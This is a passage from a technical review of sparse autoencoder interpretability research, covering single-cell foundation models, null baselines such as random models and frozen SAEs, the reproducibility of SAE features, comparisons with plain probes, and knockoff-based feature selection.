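| Features with an annotation, by layer | 45–59% | 29–34% |

To annotate a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes on which it activated most strongly on average, then tested statistically whether any pathway, process or similar group in five databases contained more of them than expected by chance. If a pathway includes 1% of all genes, 20 random genes would include 0.2 of its members on average, so finding five would be clear evidence that the overlap was not due to chance.

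This test is easier to pass than an F1 above 0.5, because it considers only the top 20 genes and a feature passes if any one of thousands of groups fits. Genes in the same pathway also tend to rise and fall together, so clusters of correlated genes from the raw measurements would probably pass often too. Comparing the features' pass rate with that of such clusters would show how much of the 29–59% is due to the models.

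Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, identified the genes behind a feature more directly. For a cell that activated the feature, they found the most similar cells that didn't, replaced one gene's value at a time with the value from those cells, and measured how much the feature weakened. An immunologist then examined 20 features and 20 neurons from each of two models, scGPT and scVI, without knowing which were which. The features were easier to interpret than the neurons, but nearly half of them could not be interpreted by either the immunologist or an automatic search of known pathways.

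### What "invisible" means

Kendiukhov also reports that 99.8% of Geneformer's features are invisible to singular value decomposition (SVD). A feature counted as visible if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with one of the 50 perpendicular axes along which the activations vary most. A feature that combines three of these axes equally would count as invisible, because its cosine similarity with each is only 0.58, even though the 50 axes together represent it perfectly. The result shows that SAE features rarely coincide with single SVD axes, but it doesn't show that SVD misses the information.

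Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer stores at least 82,525 concepts in 1,152 dimensions, a ratio of more than 70 to one. But that total combines the features of 18 layers, each with its own 1,152 dimensions. Within a layer the ratio is four to one, because Kendiukhov chose a dictionary with four times as many features as the layer has dimensions. Nearly all the features are active, but, as with the forecasting models, that alone doesn't establish superposition.

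There is better evidence that some of Geneformer's features affect its output. Kendiukhov removed 50 well-annotated features one at a time. For the median feature, removal affected genes that fit the annotation 2.36 times as much as other genes. In scGPT the ratio was 0.98, or almost no difference, but that experiment had set every gene's activity to the same value because the original values were missing.

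### Co-expression or regulation

Genes can rise and fall together without either controlling the other, which biologists call co-expression. Regulation is directed: a protein called a transcription factor switches its target genes on or off. To find out whether Geneformer's features represent regulation, Kendiukhov used data from an experiment that had turned down one gene at a time in K562 cells, a line of leukaemia cells. The test has four steps:

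1. Run Geneformer on 20 cells in which a given transcription factor is turned down, and encode the activations of layer 11 with the SAE.
2. Find the features whose strength differs clearly from their strength in untreated cells.
3. Check whether the top genes of these features include more of the factor's known targets, as listed in a database called TRRUST, than chance would explain.
4. Count the factors for which at least one feature passes. Their share is the perturbation specificity.

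Turning down a gene changed at least one feature for 92 of the 100 genes tested, 48 of which were transcription factors. But only 3 of these 48 passed the third step, a specificity of 6.2%.

Kendiukhov then tested whether the SAE had caused the poor result. It had been trained only on K562 cells, so Kendiukhov trained another on a mixture of K562 cells and cells from the immune system, kidney and lung. With the new SAE, 5 of the 48 factors passed (10.4%), none of them among the original three. Kendiukhov concludes that the limit is in Geneformer, which represents co-expression but hardly any regulation.

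The lack of overlap suggests that the passes were luck. If each factor had a 5% chance of passing by accident, two or three of the 48 would pass. But finding nothing is informative only if the test would have detected regulation that the model represented, and there are several reasons to doubt that it would have.

The control changed the SAE's training data but kept its size, sparsity and design. None of the training cells had a gene turned down. At layer 11 the original SAE also left 18% of the variance unexplained. Turning down one factor probably changes the activations much less than ordinary differences between cells do, so a feature for it would hardly lower the reconstruction error. If a linear probe on the raw activations identified a factor's targets and the SAE features did not, the problem would be in the SAE.

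The test also relied on little data. On average, 2.5 features responded to each gene, so there were only about 50 top genes in which to find known targets. TRRUST lists only a fraction of the true targets, as Kendiukhov acknowledges, and some of those may be inactive in leukaemia cells. Running the third step on the genes whose measured activity changed, without any model, would show the highest score one could reasonably expect. If only 10% of factors passed even then, a score of 6.2% would be weak evidence about Geneformer.

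A high score would also have been hard to interpret. Geneformer received the treated cells as input, so any change in the target genes was already in the input, and a feature could respond to that change without representing its cause. A more informative test would lower the factor in the input of an untreated cell and check whether the model's predictions for the targets change.

Kendiukhov's earlier study of attention weights in both models gives some support to the conclusion drawn from the SAE. Adding the weights to simple gene-level scores did not improve predictions of regulation. However, attention weights are an uncertain guide to what a model computes.

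A follow-up by Kendiukhov (2026), *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, removed SAE features one at a time and recorded which features in later layers changed. It converted these links into predictions about pairs of genes and compared 282,250 of them with experiments that turned genes down in real cells. The predictions got the direction of the effect right 56.4% of the time (chance is 50%), and their correlation with the size of the effect was 0.038. But the predictions came from lists of each feature's top genes, which group genes that are active together, so they can't show what the model represents outside the SAE.

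The same study shows that results can depend heavily on the dictionary. With SAEs trained on several tissues, 68.8% of the links in K562 cells joined features that shared an annotation. Feeding the model cells from other tissues hardly changed the share (68.5%). With SAEs trained only on K562 cells, it was 52.9%, although that analysis also covered 18 layers instead of four.

So the evidence fits Kendiukhov's conclusion about Geneformer but doesn't establish it. A clearer answer requires a system whose true regulation is known. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) built one by simulating cells with 128 genes and a fixed regulatory network. They trained scGPT from scratch on these cells, added a second neural network to predict the effect of changing a gene, and traced the predictions back to the input genes.

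These attributions identified a gene's direct targets somewhat better than they identified the "targets" in randomly rewired networks where every gene kept its number of connections. They did not show whether the targets would go up or down. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues then repeated the test as if they knew the regulation of only the six genes that changed most in each experiment, which is closer to the situation with real cells. The attributions still matched the true targets better than random ones, but no better than they matched the targets in the rewired networks. The comparison with random targets alone might have led the researchers to conclude that the model had learned the network.

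Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not use SAEs, but their simulation could help answer the open question about Geneformer. Researchers could train an SAE on the simulated model and run the same four-step test with a complete list of targets, alongside linear probes and the measured changes in gene activity. If the probes found the regulation and the SAE features did not, a score like 6.2% could no longer count as evidence about the model.

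## Whether the features describe the model or only its data

An SAE feature can match a concept for at least three reasons. The model may have learned the concept, the concept may already have been easy to read from the input, or a search through thousands of features may have found a match by luck. To find out which, researchers repeat the analysis on a null baseline, where there is nothing learned to find. If the baseline results are equally good, the original results are not evidence of what the model learned.

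Suppose 80% of a trained model's features get a convincing label, and so do 75% of an untrained model's. A convincing label is then only 1.07 times as likely for the trained model, which makes it very weak evidence of learning. The untrained model's labels may still be correct, because a feature that fires on percent signs describes the text accurately whether or not training produced it.

| Null baseline | What researchers randomise | What they leave alone | What an equally good result suggests |
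| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random model | The model's weights | The data and the SAE's training | The result comes from the input or the architecture |
| Frozen SAE | Part of the SAE | The trained model and the data | The result doesn't depend on what that part of the SAE learned |
| Shuffled labels | Which input has which label | The model and the SAE | The search would find a match for any labels |

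A result that beats one of these baselines may not beat another. For example, features from an untrained language model would predict true film review labels much better than shuffled ones, because the word "excellent" predicts a positive review in any network that represents different words differently.

Comparing against shuffled labels matters most when there are many features and few labelled examples. With 32,000 independent features and 100 texts, the best feature would have a correlation of about 0.4 with random labels. With 10,000 texts, the correlation would be about 0.04.

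### SAEs on untrained language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three random versions. One was the model before any training. For the other two, they replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, but in one of them they kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent word pieces at the input).

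They scored 100 features per SAE with fuzzing, a version of the autointerpretability score. A language model is given a description of a feature and texts with some words marked, and it predicts whether the feature fires on those words. For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider for small models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding of a clear difference in a one-layer model.

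Heap and colleagues also ran the trained model on inputs where every word piece got a new random embedding each time it occurred. The scores fell to about chance, although a random network had scored well when each word piece kept the same embedding. Consistent embeddings probably matter because they lead even a random network to give the same word similar activations each time. An SAE can then devote a feature to that word, and a language model can easily describe that feature.

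Heap and colleagues did separate trained from random models with another measure, the entropy of each feature's activity across word pieces, which is zero for a feature that fires on only one. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, while features in the random models mostly continued to fire on one or a few word pieces. Similarly, the features of the shuffled ESM-2 protein model matched amino acid types but no Swiss-Prot concepts. A feature can get a full score on the fuzzing test by recognising a single word, so the test can't reveal this difference.

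### Structure in the input or structure from the network

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for why an SAE can decompose a random network's activations at all. The first is that the input already consists of sparse features and the network preserves them. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z lists the strengths of a few active features and the columns of D are their directions. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W produces

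Wx = (WD)z

The strengths are the same as before, and only the directions have changed, so an SAE may still be able to find them.

The second explanation is that a random network adds sparse structure of its own. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through small random networks and measured how sparsely an SAE could reconstruct the data before and after. Data made of sparse features was much easier to reconstruct than random noise before passing through the network, but there was little difference between them afterward. Real word vectors also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random network.

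They leave open which explanation matters more. The first seems necessary to explain the interpretability scores, because structure that a network adds to noise would not correspond to words. Scores were at chance when the embeddings were inconsistent, which supports this, although that control used trained weights. A random network with inconsistent embeddings would be a cleaner test.

Images are an extreme case of the first explanation. Olshausen and Field got oriented edges directly from photographs, with no model to interpret, so an edge feature in an early layer is weak evidence of what an image model has learned.

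### SAEs with random parts

Testing an SAE on a random model doesn't show whether it finds the right features in a trained one. To study this, Korznikov and colleagues first tested four SAE designs on artificial activations with 3,200 true directions. Three of the designs explained 71% of the variance but found only 7–9% of the directions.

This is possible partly because some directions were much more common than others. The most common was about 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest. Under the formula that generated the data, the most common 8% account for over half of all activity, so an SAE that finds only these can still explain much of the variance. The rarest directions were active about three times in a million samples, so it is less surprising that the SAEs missed them. The TopK SAE did best, with 43%.

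Rarity is only part of the explanation. When Korznikov and colleagues made all directions equally common, the same three designs still explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. TopK found 99.9%, so the activations contained enough information to recover the directions.

Nobody knows the true directions in a real model. For Google's language model Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared fully trained SAEs with three versions that had random parts:

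- In the frozen decoder, each feature's direction stays at its random start, while the encoder learns when the feature fires.
- In the frozen encoder, the detectors stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random start.

Besides reconstruction, they compared autointerpretability scores and ran two other tests. In the probing test, they used a classifier to recognise a concept from the feature that best separated it. In the editing test, they transferred feature strengths from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

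The baselines came close to the trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and probing (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly exceeded them on editing (0.73 against 0.72). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs.

However, these scores come from different baselines. The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features, averaged over three training runs.

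| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, best feature | Probing, best five | Editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder, uniformly random | 43% | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Frozen decoder, random with the same overall spread as real activations | 57% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

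No single baseline matches the trained SAE in every column. The soft-frozen decoder, the least random of the baselines, does best of them on editing.

### How much the baselines can still learn

A direction that must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start can still turn by up to 37 degrees. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with any given concept, but turning it 37 degrees towards the concept can raise that to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random start has almost no chance of lying within 37 degrees of a given concept, but a feature can help with reconstruction or editing without pointing exactly at a concept. When they lowered the limit to 18 degrees, the variance explained fell from 79% to 69%, and the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68.

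A fully frozen decoder also leaves the encoder free to learn. The interpretability and probing tests depend on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines, and not on its direction in the decoder, so the frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline for both. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features had an interpretability score above 0.7. In probing, it scored 0.64, compared with 0.72 for the trained SAE and 0.5 for chance.

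Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than a frozen version in all 30 comparisons. They did significantly better on probing in 21 of 30 comparisons and on editing in 20 of 30. With three runs per version, a difference that is not significant could still be real.

Some of the ties on editing may also mean little. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. At the later Gemma layer, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 and every frozen version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the edits may hardly have worked there with any SAE.

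So training an SAE does improve on random parts, most clearly in reconstruction. The criticism of the tests still holds in a weaker form, because an SAE with random detectors closes more than half the gap between chance and the trained SAE's probing score.

Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained and untrained SAEs on the image model CLIP, at layers 3, 5, 7 and 9. They chose features that fired on fewer than 0.1% of images and displayed images from four points in each feature's range of responses. Some trained features at layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts than the untrained ones, but many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous.

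This comparison shows pictures but no scores, and it randomises only the SAE. CLIP kept its trained weights, which give similar pictures similar activations, so the pictures furthest along almost any direction will tend to look alike. To measure the difference, researchers could compute the published Monosemanticity Score for both kinds of SAE, and again for SAEs on an untrained CLIP.

### Different features from the same activations

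If an SAE uncovered a model's own list of features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only their random starting weights. They paired each feature in one SAE with exactly one in the other to maximize average cosine similarity, once using encoder vectors and once using decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

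On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. On Pythia-160M, two SAEs with about 33,000 features shared 42%. Larger SAEs overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs. In the speech model HuBERT, 7% to 70% of features had a match, depending on the layer.

These results imply that one SAE's dictionary is not a complete list of what a model represents, so the model may represent a concept that has no feature in that SAE. Training more SAEs helps only slowly. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

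Paulo and Belrose found that many unshared features had good descriptions, so the results don't imply that these features are noise. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the features that don't reappear. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 30% for Llama, because the model and dictionary were smaller and the matching rule ignored the encoder.

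The unstable features mattered little for reconstruction. They fired less often than the stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them, and the variance explained still barely changed. The unstable features' descriptions were also more superficial, and 39% contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for the stable features.

Some unstable features may be different descriptions of the same structure. If several concepts lie in one plane, two SAEs can cover the plane with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data with 80 features in general directions and 20 in a shared plane. SAE features for the 80 in general directions reappeared across SAEs almost every time, but those for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

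In GPT-2, the subspace of one SAE's unstable features also covered the unstable features of other SAEs well. This is weaker evidence for the same explanation, because the unstable features effectively occupied about 60% of the layer's dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the variation in any other set of directions.

Stability did distinguish a trained model from a random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, although automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly. If a dictionary has almost no stable features, the SAE may have found nothing the model learned.

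Agreement between SAEs can also be misleading if they start from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind researchers that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection, started from the same random seed, so features that match between its SAEs may match partly for that reason. Korznikov and colleagues found that one of their SAEs explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training, when most directions had hardly moved from their random starting values.

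Learning reproducible features also takes more data than learning to reconstruct activations well. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million activations. An SAE trained on 5 million activations from Gemma-2-2B had reconstruction close to that of the large SAE, but only 2% of its features had a strict match in the large one. With 50 million activations, 29% did. This could be a bigger problem for robots or hospital records, where data is scarcer than text.

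### SAE features against plain probes

If an SAE separates a model's concepts, its features should be good inputs for a classifier that recognises those concepts, especially when there are few training examples. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-9B in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), using 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or a headline appeared on a front page. For each task, they trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average values differed most between the two classes. They compared it with five standard methods that used the model's activations directly.

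Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each task on separate validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, because trying many SAEs and reporting the best test score would favour the SAEs unfairly. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Including them also did not improve the average score when examples were few or classes were unbalanced.

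They also did no better than logistic regression on plain activations when some training labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One feature recognised the English phrase "living room" almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99 where 0.5 is chance. On French translations of the same texts, its score fell to 0.64 because it doesn't fire on the French phrase.

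The choice of baseline changed the result. SAE probes that used only the last word piece of a text beat the plain probes on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each feature's maximum over the whole text raised this to 19.6%. But the figure fell to 8.7% when the plain probes also used the whole text, through a small learned attention step.

Kantamneni and Engels first posted hopeful results on the forum LessWrong. They later called their findings substantially more negative, because ordinary logistic regression had worked as well even in the case studies that had most excited them.

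These experiments test whether the features are useful for classification, not whether they are real. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a model's true features might help a probe only a little. They also found a feature that fired on ungrammatical sentences, including many that a standard grammar dataset labels as correct. Logistic regression exposed these labelling errors too, but the single feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

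### Whether the benchmarks can measure small gaps

A gap of 0.03 between a trained SAE and a baseline is informative only if the test can measure it reliably. Chanin scored the same Gemma-2-2B SAE five times with different random seeds, so any differences between the scores were noise. On the standard probing test with one feature, two single scores must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. For interpretability, the threshold is 0.016.

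Korznikov and colleagues found an interpretability gap of 0.03 from single runs, which by this standard is small but probably real. Their probing gap is below the threshold for single scores. They averaged three runs, which reduces the noise, but the gap was not significant in their own test either. The threshold is only 0.004 in a version of the probing test that uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues instead of five.

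Some tests have worse problems than noise. Targeted Probe Perturbation removes the features most important for one class, such as a profession, and checks whether only that class becomes harder to recognise. With 500 features removed, its score fell as SAEs trained for longer. On artificial data with known features, the score from its standard version barely correlated with how closely an SAE had recovered the true directions. The test for removing spurious correlations ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Probing scores tracked the true quality of SAEs fairly well, although SAEs of quite different quality often got nearly perfect scores.

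Chanin couldn't check the interpretability or editing scores in this way, because they require real text or a real language model. Researchers also use automatic interpretability scores for images and proteins, and this check doesn't cover those scores either.

### Knockoffs

Shuffling labels shows how many matches a whole search would find by luck. Knockoffs, a statistical method, can instead select individual features while limiting the expected share of false discoveries. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied knockoffs to 512 highly active SAE features in Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labeled positive or negative.

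For every feature, the method generates an artificial copy, the knockoff. It has the same correlations with the other features as the original, but no connection of its own to the labels. A classifier then receives all 512 features and all 512 knockoffs. The score of each feature is

W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its knockoff|

If a feature adds nothing to what the other features reveal about the label, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are luck. The method chooses the smallest cutoff t for which

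(1 + number of scores at or below −t) / (number of scores at or above t) ≤ 0.1

Enkhbayar's cutoff kept 129 features. On average, no more than a tenth of the features the method selects should be false discoveries. To meet that limit, the method counts the scores at least as far below zero as the cutoff is above it, adds one, and requires the total to be at most 10% of the number of features kept. There can therefore have been at most 11 such scores, since 12/129 is 9% and 13/129 is just over 10%.

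Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of features represent noise or spurious correlations, but this does not follow. The method limits false discoveries but can miss real ones. A feature for dates or place names may also be meaningful but unrelated to whether a review is positive.

The guarantee depends on the knockoffs having the right distribution. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, although feature strengths are never negative and many are zero. A feature that passes is associated with the label, but the model may not use it. A feature for the word "excellent" could pass in a random network too. Knockoffs can therefore replace shuffled labels, but not the random-model baseline.

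### Baselines for other kinds of data

Researchers have run some null baselines for every kind of data, but seldom the same ones.

| Kind of data | Null baselines that researchers ran | Baseline that would add most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images | Probes on an untrained network, shuffled captions, a circle with random noise, untrained SAEs on CLIP | Scores for SAEs on an untrained image model |
| Speech and music | Steering with random directions or features, subspaces in two untrained speech models | SAEs on an untrained speech model |
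| Time series | Shuffled target responses | SAEs on an untrained forecaster |
| Proteins | SAEs on ESM-2 with shuffled weights, an untrained dictionary for RumiFold | A frozen encoder on a trained protein model |
| Single cells | Randomly rewired gene networks | Clusters of genes from the raw measurements |
| Board games and Sokoban | Probes on random networks, on the raw board and for random targets, steering with random directions | Interventions with random directions in Othello-GPT |
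| Robots | An untrained policy, random directions, shuffled labels | A frozen encoder on a trained policy |

The robot study by Ahmed and colleagues comes closest to a full set of controls. Most of the image, speech and forecasting studies did not train SAEs on an untrained model, though that baseline may matter most in these areas. A patch's colour, a loud noise and a jump in a series are present in the raw input, so an untrained network could easily pass them on. Mishra's ablations on Chronos also lack a simpler control, the forecasting error with the full reconstruction and no feature removed.

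An untrained model is less likely to match a trained one when the concept doesn't appear directly in the input. In a 2024 study of board-game models cited by Heap and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues found far more meaningful structure with SAEs on trained chess models than on random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that text differs because its concepts are naturally rare, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be. The input format may also matter. The chess models received a list of moves, which doesn't directly show which piece stands on which square, so a network has to work out the position before an SAE can find it.
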